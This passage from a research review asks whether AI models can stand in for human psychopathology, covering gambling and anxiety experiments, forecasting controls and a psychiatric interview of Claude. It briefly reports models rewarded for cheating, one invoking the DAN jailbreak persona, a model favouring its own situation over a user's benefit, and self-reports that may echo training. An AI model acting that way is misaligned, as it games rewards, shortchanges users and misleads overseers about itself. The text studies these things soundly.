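| Stake set at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks again each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
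| Model picks again each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Nearly all of the difference came from being able to revise the stake. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting causes bankruptcy because it lets the model choose a new stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens.

But the table also fits a more ordinary explanation. With a fixed stake of $70, one loss leaves $30 and the next bet takes all of it, so stopping is an obvious choice. A model that can change its stake can keep playing with a smaller bet, and Llama always kept playing. Anyone who keeps playing a losing game will eventually go bankrupt, even without raising a bet.

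Lee and colleagues could separate the two explanations by letting Llama lower its stake but not raise it. If bankruptcy stayed near 85%, the problem would be a failure to stop. If it fell towards 5%, raising the stake would be causing most of the bankruptcies. These are different faults, though clinicians would recognise either as a sign of problem gambling.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models simply imitate a player they have just read about. They put a worked example in the prompt, showing either a cautious player or one who kept raising the stakes. For the three models run on their developers' servers, each tested under both betting rules, the example clearly changed only one of the six results. Gemini's bankruptcy rate with free bets was 21% after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. A mistake in the examples also made the escalating player look slightly too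 successful. The results make it less likely that models copy an example in the prompt, but they could still be repeating what they learned about gamblers from their training text.

Telling the models in the prompt that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best had a larger effect. With free bets, the bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% for Gemini, from 15% to 0% for Gemma, and from 82% to 47% for Llama. People with a gambling problem often know that the odds are against them and play anyway, so of the three models, only Llama still looks much like them after this advice.

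### Hints in the prompt

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) audit 43 studies, including this one. They point out that half of the prompts mention a possible hidden pattern. Believing that a random machine has a pattern is one of the gambling errors the experiment looks for, so these prompts describe the belief under study. They add that the reasoning scored as an illusion of control was most prominent with those prompts.

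This criticism weakens the evidence from the models' reasoning more than the evidence from their bets. The hint appeared equally often with fixed and free bets, so it cannot explain the whole difference between them, although it might make free bets more dangerous. Lee and colleagues also checked games without the hint, where four models talked about patterns more with free bets than with fixed bets, and Gemini and Llama talked about them less.

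The models' written reasoning is weak evidence for other reasons too. Lee and colleagues searched it for words such as "recover" and "win back", and found more of them with free bets in five of the six models. But one of their examples of loss recovery comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote that "we might be tempted to increase the bet to recover losses faster" and then warned that this could use up its funds. A word search counts this as loss chasing, though it is closer to an argument against chasing. In another slot-machine experiment, *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's own risk scores did not reliably predict the size of its bets.

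### Inside Gemma and Llama

The weights of Gemma and Llama are public, so Lee and colleagues could examine the models' internal activity at each decision. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then used 200 of these features to predict how aggressively the model would bet, after removing the variation explained by its balance and the round number. On the slot machine, the prediction accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's bets and 11% in Llama's. The activity therefore contains some information about the coming bet, but not enough to predict it well.

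A model may carry information without using it. Lee and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity to see whether its behaviour changes. Adding the pattern that their prediction relied on did not change the model's bets.

They then built a different pattern directly from the bets, by taking the average activity in the quarter of rounds with the boldest bets and subtracting the average in the quarter with the most cautious bets. Adding this pattern raised the bets by more than adding random patterns of the same size did, though the test on Llama used only five random patterns. Removing the bet-based pattern lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%.

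This is good evidence that the pattern helps to set the size of bets, but the pattern could simply be a tendency to write larger numbers. In a separate run on Gemma, adding the pattern had a slightly stronger effect after a loss than after a win, which supports a link with losses. In the investment task, the pattern that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets made it choose risky gambles less often. Lee and colleagues had predicted this from the angle between the two tasks' patterns, but it counts against a general urge to gamble, which would presumably increase both the bets and the risky choices.

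### Newer models

All six models are small, superseded or both, and newer ones appear to handle simple gambles better. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered models single choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. GPT-4o-mini, which Lee and colleagues also tested, took the gamble in 53.6% of the cases where it was worth less than the sure amount. Five newer models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, each did so in between 0.2% and 10% of those cases. However, single choices can't show whether the newer models chase losses, because there is no earlier loss to chase.

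Results look worse in longer games. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had newer models bet on a full season of English football. Every model lost money on average, several lost everything in some runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. But the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, and the models had to place at least one bet every match day. The losses may reflect poor forecasting or badly sized bets, and they can't show whether a model would have stopped betting if allowed to.

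*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) includes a more direct check on chasing. It compares the risk that trading agents took after a win, after one loss and after two losses in a row, and finds no increase in risk or in the number of trades. However, these agents worked under trading rules, which may explain the result. None of these studies has a newer model play a game that loses money on average, with a free choice of stake and permission to leave, as Lee and colleagues did with their models.

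### What the word "addiction" would add

Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction* reported the study as a discovery about addiction itself, but Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of behaviour. They do not claim that models have craving or withdrawal, or that they have experiences or suffer.

Described without the word "addiction", the main result is that some models bet more in total when they may revise their stake after a loss. In the experiment that added one freedom at a time, Llama staked about $68 a game when the stake was set for it and about $490 when it could choose again each round. Calling this addiction would add that a history of gambling has changed the gambler and that the change lasts. Losing everything on a first evening in a casino would not show such a change in a person. The experiment could not show one in a model, because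 the weights stay the same during play and the same model therefore starts every game.

Models could also resemble human gamblers in more specific ways. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, as when a share has fallen but they have not sold it, and less risk once the loss is settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) described both kinds of loss to language models and asked for their next bet. Larger settled losses made the models bet more, which is the opposite of what people do.

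A test of addiction would have to give the model a history of gambling. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on a slot machine that pays out at random and lets the model choose its stakes, and give an identical copy the same rewards for work that involves no betting. The experimenter would then have both copies play a new losing game, tell them the odds, and instruct them to stop after the first loss. If the freedom to change stakes fully explains the gambling behavior, the two copies should do equally badly.

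If the gambling copy bet more, that would not be enough to show addiction, because ordinary reward learning also predicts it. The experimenter would next train the habit away by letting the machine stop paying out, and later show the model the original slot machine again. The word "addiction" would start to be justified if the gambling copy took up betting again much more quickly than the other copy learned to bet, and if a told copy, an untrained one that had only read the same history, did not take up betting that quickly.

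## Checking whether a model only repeats what it has read about people

A language model's training text contains a lot about gamblers, and probably even more about anxious people. When a model acts like one of them, some process in it may work as it does in the person, or the model may only be reproducing behavior described in its training text. Questionnaires make these explanations especially hard to separate, because textbooks and patients' own accounts already describe how people answer them.

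### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard questionnaire on how anxious a person feels at the moment. The person rates 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much so), so the total ranges from 20 to 80. In people, a total of up to 37 usually counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more as high anxiety.

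With the questionnaire alone, GPT-4 averaged 30.8. The researchers then put a story of about 300 words before each statement, in which someone described a traumatic event such as a car accident, an ambush or an attack by a stranger. The average rose to 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for the accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. An exercise that GPT had written to suit chatbots lowered it the most, to 35.6.

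A neutral text about parliaments with two chambers raised the score less than any of the trauma stories did, and a neutral text from a vacuum-cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the relaxation exercises did. So the content of the texts mattered, not just their length. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and accept that language models can't experience emotions as people do.

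In 2026 the biopsychologist Magdalena Wekenborg and her colleagues took the idea further in *The Lancet Digital Health*, proposing language models as experimental systems for psychiatry, in which researchers could refine hypotheses and try out talking therapies. They used standard prompts to induce seven states, including sadness, anger and stress, in six models, according to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026). The models rated their own level of each state, and mindfulness exercises lowered the ratings. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), Wekenborg suggested that developers of a new therapy might one day have to show that it works on language models before trying it on people.

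She defends the idea by comparing the models with laboratory animals. Researchers can remove a gene from a mouse and see something that looks a bit like a personality disorder. They wouldn't say the mouse has the disorder, but they can still use it to study parts of the disorder and how a treatment affects them. A language model would be even more convenient than a mouse, because researchers can copy it, record everything it reads and ask it questions.

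### What the rat hasn't read

Someone who had read a few clinical textbooks but never used GPT-4 could guess most of Ben-Zion and colleagues' results. A person who has just described an ambush will probably rate "I am tense" highly, then lower after a breathing exercise. GPT-4 could produce the same ratings by extrapolating from its training text, with nothing inside it that works like anxiety.

A language model might give up after repeated failures because of the failures themselves, or because people in the stories it has read often give up after failing repeatedly. Animal researchers never had to rule out the second explanation. A rat that has received electric shocks it could not escape may later fail to escape shocks even when it can. The rat has read nothing about helplessness, so its passivity has to come from what happened to it.

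Wekenborg told Nautilus that audiences regularly ask her whether the model just recognises the study design and gives the expected answers. She replies that it could, that nobody knows, and that the important thing is that the output changes. This is a good answer for a hospital that wants to know how a chatbot will reply to a distressed user, since a worse reply does harm whatever its cause. But a researcher who wants to learn about patients needs to know the cause. If a therapy lowers a model's ratings only because texts about therapy usually end with people feeling better, we learn little about patients from the result.

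Wekenborg and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on the model rating itself. After a prompt that induced sadness, a model completed sentences more negatively, as sad people tend to do. The neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* that the researchers measured this in only one model. One would also expect gloomy sentences to follow a gloomy passage in a book, so this result doesn't rule out extrapolation either.

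### What an identical copy shows

Schulz and Scheuber set out three criteria for claiming that a state in a machine corresponds to a process in people. First, the machine's history must have changed something in it. Second, nothing but a process shared with people should explain that change. The third criterion is which theory of the condition in people the change fits, and it matters only once a study has met the first two.

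The first criterion is much easier to meet with machines than with people, because a researcher can give a trauma story to one copy of a model and not to another. The researcher has to run each copy many times, because a model's output is partly random. If the two sets of outputs still differ, the story caused the difference, though the comparison doesn't show which part of the story did. Ben-Zion and colleagues' baseline provided this kind of comparison.

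Their study only partly meets the criterion, because a changed score doesn't show what kind of change occurred. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish what a machine can do when a task calls for it (an ability) from what it does when its abilities are intact (a disposition). A pupil who hands in a blank exam paper gets zero whether they didn't know the answers or didn't feel like writing them down. Similarly, GPT-4's score doesn't show whether the stories made it worse at anything or changed any of its choices.

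A study should also record how long the change lasts. In 1958 Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis under amphetamine looked exactly like paranoid schizophrenia. Experimenters later produced the psychosis in volunteers, and it cleared up within days of the last dose. Diagnostic manuals still separate a disorder caused by a drug from an independent one partly by whether it outlasts the drug. With a model, the researcher removes any file of notes that it keeps and reads at the start of every conversation, then starts a new conversation. The change will disappear if the earlier context was producing it and persist if it is in the weights.

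The researchers sent GPT-4 each of the questionnaire's 20 statements separately, each time with the whole story first, so its "anxiety" did not carry over from one answer to the next. The result can still be useful. Amphetamine psychosis was temporary too, and researchers learned about schizophrenia from it because the same drugs relieved both. But to claim that a model has become anxious, or that a treatment has cured it, researchers would have to show a change that persists in a new conversation.

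### Three ways to bring about a state

Schulz and Scheuber also sort states by how they arise. A state arises by description when the model's input names or shows it, as a trauma story does. It arises by consequences when it follows from the results of the model's own actions, such as lost bets or repeated tool failures, and nothing in the input names it. In a direct intervention, the experimenter changes the model's weights or internal activity. Each of the three can have temporary or lasting effects.

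| Route | Temporary change | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A trauma story in front of a questionnaire | Training on documents about misbehaving AI |
| Consequences | A run of losses on a slot machine | Thousands of rewards for cheating |
| Direct intervention | Steering, for as long as it is switched on | Editing the weights |

A study can mix these routes by accident. Lee and colleagues' slot-machine experiment used both consequences (the lost bets) and a description (the hint about a hidden pattern).

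A 2004 experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps shows why it matters how people learn a fear. They taught three groups to fear a picture of a face. One group received an electric shock after seeing the face, a second watched somebody else receive the shock, and a third was only told that a shock would follow. When the face appeared again, all three groups reacted, as measured by how well their skin conducted electricity. When the face was shown too briefly for anyone to see it consciously, the people who had received the shock or watched it still reacted, but those who had only been told about it did not.

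If Olsson and Phelps had tested only the visible face, they might have concluded that all three groups had learned the same fear. The people in the third group, who were only told about the shock, weren't pretending, since their skin reacted too. So a description can produce a real response in a person, and we shouldn't dismiss a model's state just because a text induced it. But being told about the shock had a different effect from receiving it, and it took an unusual test to show this. An equivalent test for a model would measure something its training text says little about, such as how quickly it learns a new task.

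### Forecasting the anxiety study

Schulz and Scheuber take their second criterion from clinical neuropsychology, where a low score on a memory test may be due to brain damage, a bad night's sleep or faking. Psychologists check for faking with a separate test, in which the patient picks which of two items he saw earlier. On 50 such questions, somebody who remembers nothing should get about 25 right. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right by guessing is about 1 in 84,000, so a patient who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

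Schulz and Scheuber want researchers to rule out each rival explanation of a model's behaviour with a separate test. The first explanation is that the model is extrapolating from its training text. To test this, researchers give the same input to independent language models, which were trained on the same public literature, and ask them to predict the result.

1. Choose the input and the measure, and decide in advance how close a forecast has to come to count as a match.
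2. Choose at least two forecasting models whose developers did not make the model under test. If possible, one of them should be older than the study.
3. Ask each forecasting model whether it knows the study.
4. Show it the input and explain what will be measured. Ask it to predict the result for a person who has read the input, and then for a model that has, using several wordings.
5. Run the experiment many times to find out how much the result varies on its own.
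6. Compare every forecast with every result. If the forecasts got the direction and rough size of a difference right, that difference can't tell a state from a continuation of the text. If they missed it and it keeps appearing, look for its cause inside the model.
7. Publish the prompts, settings, model versions and all the forecasts.

A copy of the model under test would make a poor forecaster. A correct prediction might only reflect running the same weights twice on the same question, and a wrong one would also be weak evidence, because models are bad at predicting their own behaviour without special training.

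Schulz and Scheuber tried the procedure on the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each read the original texts and predicted what a person would score. All three correctly predicted the two overall effects, a rise after the trauma stories and a fall after the relaxation exercises, and the size of each. They did not get the score for each combination of texts right. All three also said that they did not know the study, but two of them came out after the study, and a model may have learned a result in training without being able to recall the paper.

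The effect of a successful forecast can be written as a sum in probability. Let S be the idea that GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety, and T the idea that it only continued the text. Then

odds of S over T after the study = odds before × p(result | S) / p(result | T)

Suppose an anxious GPT-4 would produce these scores 90% of the time. If a GPT-4 that only continued the text would produce them 10% of the time, the scores raise the odds of a real state ninefold, but if it would also produce them 90% of the time, the odds don't change. Researchers who find a human-like response can easily assume that a model only continuing the text would rarely produce it, and they can use the forecast to check.

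The same calculation shows why a successful forecast doesn't prove that the state is absent. A man's friends may predict exactly how nervous he will be on a plane, but his fear is still real. GPT-4 may have had something like anxiety, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it did.

The forecasts missed two results. First, in the original study, GPT-4's score also fell somewhat when the vacuum-cleaner manual followed the trauma story. This fall did not appear when Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on the three forecasting models and GPT-4o. It may have been a chance result, or a quirk of the older GPT-4, which they did not rerun. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation exercises than any forecast had predicted. Something in that model's training may have made it respond unusually strongly to calming text. Schulz and Scheuber don't count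 this as evidence of a state, but they think it would be a sensible place to start looking inside the model.

The procedure is new, and Schulz and Scheuber have tried it on only one published study. A forecast can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as the forecasting model's sensitivity to the wording of the question. Schulz and Scheuber also acknowledge that the rule is strict, because it can reject a true match. Writers have described anxiety and depression so thoroughly that a good forecaster will predict almost any human-like answer, so a questionnaire study of these conditions can hardly ever pass. This is a good reason to choose a different measure, as Olsson and Phelps did when they showed the face too briefly to see.

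### Telling a copy instead of training it

A forecasting model works from text, so it is hard to use when the change comes from training. If a developer has rewarded a model ten thousand times for cheating, no single text contains that history. A forecast from a summary of the training would only show that an outsider can guess how the experiment will turn out.

For these cases, Schulz and Scheuber propose a told copy. The researcher takes the model from before the training and puts the training examples, or a description of the training, in its context. The copy then takes the same test as the trained model, with the material still in its context.

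For example, the original model might cheat on 10% of new tasks and the trained one on 60%. A told copy reads that it has earned ten thousand rewards for cheating. If it then cheats on 55% of the tasks, reading about the training has nearly the same effect as the training itself, and the experiment gives no reason to think that training produced anything like a compulsion. If the told copy cheats on only 12%, training had an effect that the description did not. Extrapolation from the description would not explain that effect, though it might still not be a compulsion.

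The second result counts only if the told copy can use this kind of information, which small models often can't. The researcher could check by telling another copy, in the same format, that it has earned ten thousand rewards for answering in French. If that copy still answers in English, the told copy's failure to cheat would mean very little.

A told copy might also behave well because it suspects a test. A model that reads a long account of its own cheating just before it gets a chance to cheat has fairly good reason to be suspicious. Højmark and colleagues reduced this risk by using training instead of instructions. Schulz and Scheuber consider a told copy that lacks the change weaker evidence than a wrong forecast, since reading and training may have different effects anyway. None of the studies they audited of models trained on text had tried either test.

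### Personas, answering habits, leaked questions and damage

A told copy does not rule out another way that training text could produce the change. Language models learn many personas (characters with their own voice and attitudes) from text, and rewards can strengthen one of them. Schulz and Scheuber cite a reasoning model that was rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Its written reasoning began to mention DAN more often, a character that internet users invented to get chatbots to drop their safety rules. The model may have taken on a role it had already learned from text, without learning anything new about its situation.

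To test whether a model is only playing a character it learned from text, a researcher can ask a copy that hasn't had the training being studied to play that character. If the copy shows the same change, the character alone may explain it. The researcher can also look for a pattern of internal activity that goes with the character, remove it, and see whether the change remains. A third test is to repeat the whole training on a program that has never learned from text and so has no learned characters to reproduce.

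Answering habits can also produce a score that looks clinical. Half of the statements in the anxiety questionnaire describe calm, and the scoring reverses the answers to those. A model that gives the same answer k to all 20 statements therefore always scores 10k + 10(5 − k) = 50. This counts as high anxiety in a person, but for the model it would only mean that its answers didn't depend on the statements. The same habit can't explain GPT-4's score of 67.8. Ben-Zion and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options, since models sometimes pick the first option more often. Researchers should count refusals separately, because a refusal scored as a low rating makes the model look calm.

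A model may also have seen a published questionnaire and typical answers to it in training. Rewording the statements is a simple check, which Ben-Zion and colleagues did too. But it only guards against memorised answers, because a model that has never seen a particular sentence about feeling tense can still work out from other texts how a frightened person would rate it.

Changing a model's weights or steering it may simply make it worse at everything. An agent that gives up on hard tasks after extra training might look hopeless or depressed when it has actually lost some of its ability to plan. To check for this, the experimenter can compare its results on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic, with those of an unchanged copy. Training another copy for the same number of steps on neutral material also helps, because further training on any material can cause forgetting.

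### A psychiatrist interviews Claude

An interview lets a model answer more freely than a questionnaire does, but the same rival explanations apply. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks. At Anthropic's request, an outside psychiatrist spent about 20 hours assessing an early version of the model. The psychiatrist worked in blocks of four to six hours, each split into half-hour sessions held three or four times a week. Each block took place in a single context, and the model remembered nothing from one block to the next.

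The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and conflicts by encouraging people to say whatever comes to mind. Claude came across as a relatively healthy neurotic personality, with a good grasp of reality, strong impulse control and no sign of psychosis. Its main concerns were being alone, lacking continuity, being unsure who it was, and feeling that it had to perform to earn its worth. Its main emotions were curiosity and anxiety. The psychiatrist also found it "hyper-attuned" to everything the therapist said. The report predicts that Claude will function well but be distressed about failure, and that it will probably suppress this distress to keep working.

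The psychiatrist then wrote 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts, most meant to provoke psychological defences such as denial. Mythos Preview gave a defensive answer to 2% of them, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls the whole assessment exploratory and says that the psychodynamic concepts were a way to interpret what Claude said, not to show that it works like a human mind.

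The interviews lacked the comparison that the first criterion requires, because the psychiatrist did not interview a copy of Claude that differed from it in one known way. The test of defences compares several models, but their training differed in many respects. Later models may be less defensive, or better at recognising what a psychologically healthy answer looks like. Another Claude model scored the answers, and Schulz and Scheuber would want somebody to check such a scorer against human raters.

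Extrapolation from training text is an even bigger problem here, because some of that text is about Claude itself. Anthropic trains its models on a document it calls a constitution, in which it describes the character it wants them to have and says that Claude's moral status is uncertain. Anthropic traced some of the doubts the model expressed about its own experience to training data on this subject. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, held 259 interviews with two early versions of the model and found that its behaviour and stated beliefs closely reflected the constitution's section on Claude's nature. So the psychiatrist's report that Claude is uncertain about its identity may largely reflect what Anthropic taught it to say.

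The model's statements about itself also did not reliably match its behavior. It told Eleos that it preferred creative and complex tasks, but when given a choice, it did not pick them over concrete and simple ones. Its choices also depended on who seemed to be asking. In one test, Anthropic had it choose between a small benefit to a user and a change that might improve its own situation. It chose the change 59% of the time, and more than 80% when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's model welfare team. If people's choices shifted this way in a study, psychologists would suspect that the participants had guessed what the experimenter wanted.

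The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger objection about a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, in his blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3*. He argues that it answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them. He quotes users who noticed it repeating Anthropic's own phrases about approaching its situation with curiosity. One user had the model continue the same opening line about the retirement of old models eight times and found a similar attitude in all eight continuations, whereas Opus 4.6 wrote something completely different. Another compared the model to a pupil whose school starts grading children on their mental health, and who soon learns to smile and give the answers the school wants.

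Chris Olah of Anthropic replied that the company wants Claude to give honest reports about itself. He knew of no training that he would expect to damage them, but said he could be wrong and that the model welfare team planned to investigate. His reply answers the suspicion that Anthropic deliberately coached the model, but not the broader worry, because a model that learns from a constitution how its developer hopes it will feel could pick up the right answers without coaching.

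Anthropic had already acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that a model's reports about itself might repeat phrases from its training data or perform emotions that training had rewarded. It gave several reasons for trusting this model's reports slightly more than those of earlier models. Opus 4.6 had opened 54% of its answers about its situation with the same few words, while no five-word phrase appeared in more than 8% of Mythos Preview's answers. Mythos Preview was also swayed less often by leading questions, and its reports about its emotions partly matched measurements of its internal activity. Varied wording shows that the model isn't reciting a script, but it could still be performing, and training could make its answers consistent even if they were false.

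Later system cards describe interviews with models about their circumstances, and the answers still depended on what the models had just read. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%. After it had read a draft of its own system card and many internal documents, its estimates fell to between 15% and 35%. A person might also revise such an estimate after reading new evidence, but an interviewer studying a lasting personality needs to know which of the model's answers would stay the same if it had read something else.

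Anthropic could investigate this further by taking a version of the model from before it was trained on the constitution, teaching it only to hold a conversation, and giving it the constitution to read at the start of each session. A psychiatrist would then interview this version and the finished model without knowing which was which. If the psychiatrist described both as anxious, unsure of who they were and driven to be useful, the diagnosis would add little to what we could learn by reading the constitution.

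## Deciding which theory of the human condition the machine fits

Suppose an agent keeps repeating an action that no longer does any good, but a told copy, which has only read about the agent's training, does not repeat it. The agent's behaviour might be called a compulsion. Psychiatrists disagree about what produces compulsions in people, and their theories make different predictions about what the agent will do next. Schulz and Scheuber's third criterion, the correspondence criterion, is for deciding which theory the machine fits. It applies only to what they call accounts, which are theories precise enough to predict the results of experiments.

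### How psychiatrists judge an animal model

Researchers who study mental disorder in animals face a similar question. In 1984 Willner proposed three tests for animal models of depression. A model has face validity if the animal's behaviour looks like the condition. It has predictive validity if the animal responds to the same treatments as patients. According to *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, this means the model should respond to drugs that work in patients and not to drugs that don't. A model has construct validity if the same explanation holds for the animal and the patient.

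A model of a disorder can reproduce its signs without reproducing its cause. Removing a rodent's olfactory bulbs, which process smell, makes it overactive and raises its stress hormones, and both changes also occur in depressed people. But Belzung and Lemoine (2011) note in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* that people who lose their sense of smell don't become depressed as a result. The operation therefore doesn't mimic a cause of human depression.

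Belzung and Lemoine replaced Willner's three tests with five. The table shows what each of the five compares and what part of it still applies when the model is a machine.

| Kind of validity | What should match in animal and patient | What is left for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Homological | A suitable species and strain | Nothing |
| Pathogenic | The early and later causes of the condition | A cause that carries the same information |
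| Mechanistic | The cognitive or biological mechanism | The computation, without the biology |
| Face | Behaviour and biological markers | Behaviour, which training text may explain |
| Predictive | The effects of causes and treatments | The effects of interventions other than drugs |

The causes have to be alike in meaning, but not physically. In Belzung and Lemoine's example, a cat frightens a rodent and a white bear frightens a person, and both animals mean danger. Schulz and Scheuber apply this to machines. A shock that a rat can't stop and a failure that an agent can't prevent both show that nothing the rat or the agent does will change the outcome. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that they assume this similarity of meaning in their criteria and don't test it. The assumption is a large one, because the shock also hurts the rat.

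Face and predictive validity are weak tests of a language model, because it can produce both human-like symptoms and a human-like response to a talking treatment by extrapolating from its training text. The comparison therefore rests mainly on construct validity. To test this, the researcher describes the human process as a computation (the steps that turn inputs into behaviour) and checks whether the machine carries out the same steps. Some treatments can help with this check, such as a machine version of exposure therapy, in which the machine encounters the feared situation without the feared outcome.

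### Two explanations of helplessness

The history of learned helplessness shows how hard it can be to choose between two accounts by watching behaviour. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped 16 dogs into a harness and gave each 64 electric shocks. Eight could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. For the other eight, the panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the average duration of the corresponding shock for the dogs with control. Another eight dogs received no shocks in the harness.

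A day later, the dogs with control and those without it had ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The unshocked dogs took the same test. On average, the dogs with control failed 2.63 times, the unshocked dogs 2.25 times, and the dogs without control 7.25 times. Six of the eight dogs without control failed at least nine times.

Seligman and Maier thought these dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In symbols, they had learned that

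p(shock ends | action) = p(shock ends | no action)

for everything they tried. They expected the same in the new box, so they had little reason to jump. This is the learned-expectation account. It seemed natural to look for the explanation in the dogs without control, because the dogs with control behaved just like dogs that had never been shocked.

But the same numbers could also arise if prolonged shock makes any animal passive by default and having control teaches it to suppress the passivity. On this default-passivity account, the dogs with control looked normal because control cancelled out the effect of the shock. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) write in *From helplessness to controllability* that they had not considered this possibility at the time.

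A second experiment in 1967 didn't separate the accounts either. Dogs that first learned to jump the barrier, and then received shocks they couldn't stop, still escaped normally afterwards. They might have kept their belief that jumping works, or their earlier control over the shocks might have taught them to suppress passivity.

In 2005 Amat and colleagues tested an intervention for which the accounts predict different results. They gave rats tail shocks, which some of the rats could end by turning a wheel. During the shocks they used a drug to silence the ventral medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. If the learned-expectation account is right, rats with control never come to believe that their actions are useless, so silencing the region should not make them passive later. If the default-passivity account is right, rats with control need the region to suppress their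 passivity, so silencing it should leave them helpless.

The silenced rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as other rats. A day later, in a new escape task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

Silencing this region made no difference in rats that couldn't end their shocks. This weakens a defence that could be made of the original account, which is that the region detects whether a rat's actions work, so silencing it made rats with control wrongly learn that theirs didn't. Rats without control would presumably need the same region to learn that their actions are useless. In a later experiment, Amat and colleagues activated the region in rats that couldn't end their shocks, and these rats escaped well afterwards. Seligman and Maier now hold the default-passivity account, which reverses their original one.

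Most of this work used male rats. Baratta and colleagues report that control did not protect females, although they turned the wheel as well as males did. The females relied mainly on a brain circuit for habits, while the males relied on a circuit that tracks what an action achieves. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the females' prefrontal cortex made them switch to the circuit the males used, and control then protected them too. So two animals can perform the same action equally well through different processes, and the difference may show only in what happens to them later.

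### What counts as a match

Schulz and Scheuber base the correspondence criterion on the silencing experiment. A researcher names the account being tested and its rivals, then looks for an intervention for which they predict different results. The intervention can change the cause of the state, the part of the machine that supposedly carries it, or the conditions under which it should appear or go away.

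To test an account of helplessness, the researcher needs a control copy that goes through the same actions and rewards, with only the link between them removed. An untreated copy isn't enough, because comparing against it shows only that the history as a whole had an effect.

A further condition applies to models trained on text. A result can't count in favour of the account if independent forecasters predicted it from the training text alone, because extrapolation from that text would produce it too. A result that contradicts the account counts against it whatever the forecasters predicted. Schulz and Scheuber accept the rule's strictness because they think a false claim about patients is worse than a missed match.

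A match shows that the computation the theory proposes is enough to produce the human finding in that machine. Evidence from people is still needed to show that they work the same way.

### A design for compulsion

Schulz and Scheuber work through the criterion for compulsion, which is repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. An office agent might learn by reward to reorder paper and coffee when each runs low. If the office then stops using paper, the agent will stop ordering it if it was doing so in order to have paper, but will carry on if low stock has simply come to trigger the order. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation, and they call the first kind of action goal-directed and the second habitual.

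In 2011 Gillan and colleagues gave such a test to patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but they knew less about which response earned which outcome. When the experimenters said that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for those outcomes more often than healthy people did. This could be because their goal-directed control is weak or because their habits are too strong.

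Human evidence supports both theories of OCD, overly strong habits and weak goal-directed control. *A predictive coding account of OCD* (2015) describes a later experiment by Gillan and colleagues, in which 25 patients and a comparison group learned to avoid shocks to either wrist. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode in full view. After brief training, both groups responded less to the warning for the disconnected electrode. The patients responded excessively only after long training, as expected if their habits were too strong. However, de Wit and colleagues failed in all five attempts to create habits in healthy people through very long training. They take this to favour the theory of weak goal-directed control.

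The machine version of the experiment would go as follows.

1. Train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, rewarding both for the right response to each cue.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase.
3. Test whether the agent still responds for that outcome, without giving feedback, so that it learns nothing during the test.
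4. Test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the pathway inside the agent that leads directly from the cue to the response, and repeat the test.

The accounts make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding.

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Keeps responding after brief and long training alike | Keeps responding only after long training |
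| Knowledge of outcomes | Poor | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Still responds for the worthless outcome | Stops responding for it |

If the office agent has weak goal-directed control, it has only a poor record of what each order brings. Silencing the habit doesn't improve that record, so the agent still can't identify which order to drop. If it has an excess habit, it has learned that the order brings paper and can act on this once the habit is silenced. An agent that responded only after long training but didn't improve after silencing would fit neither account.

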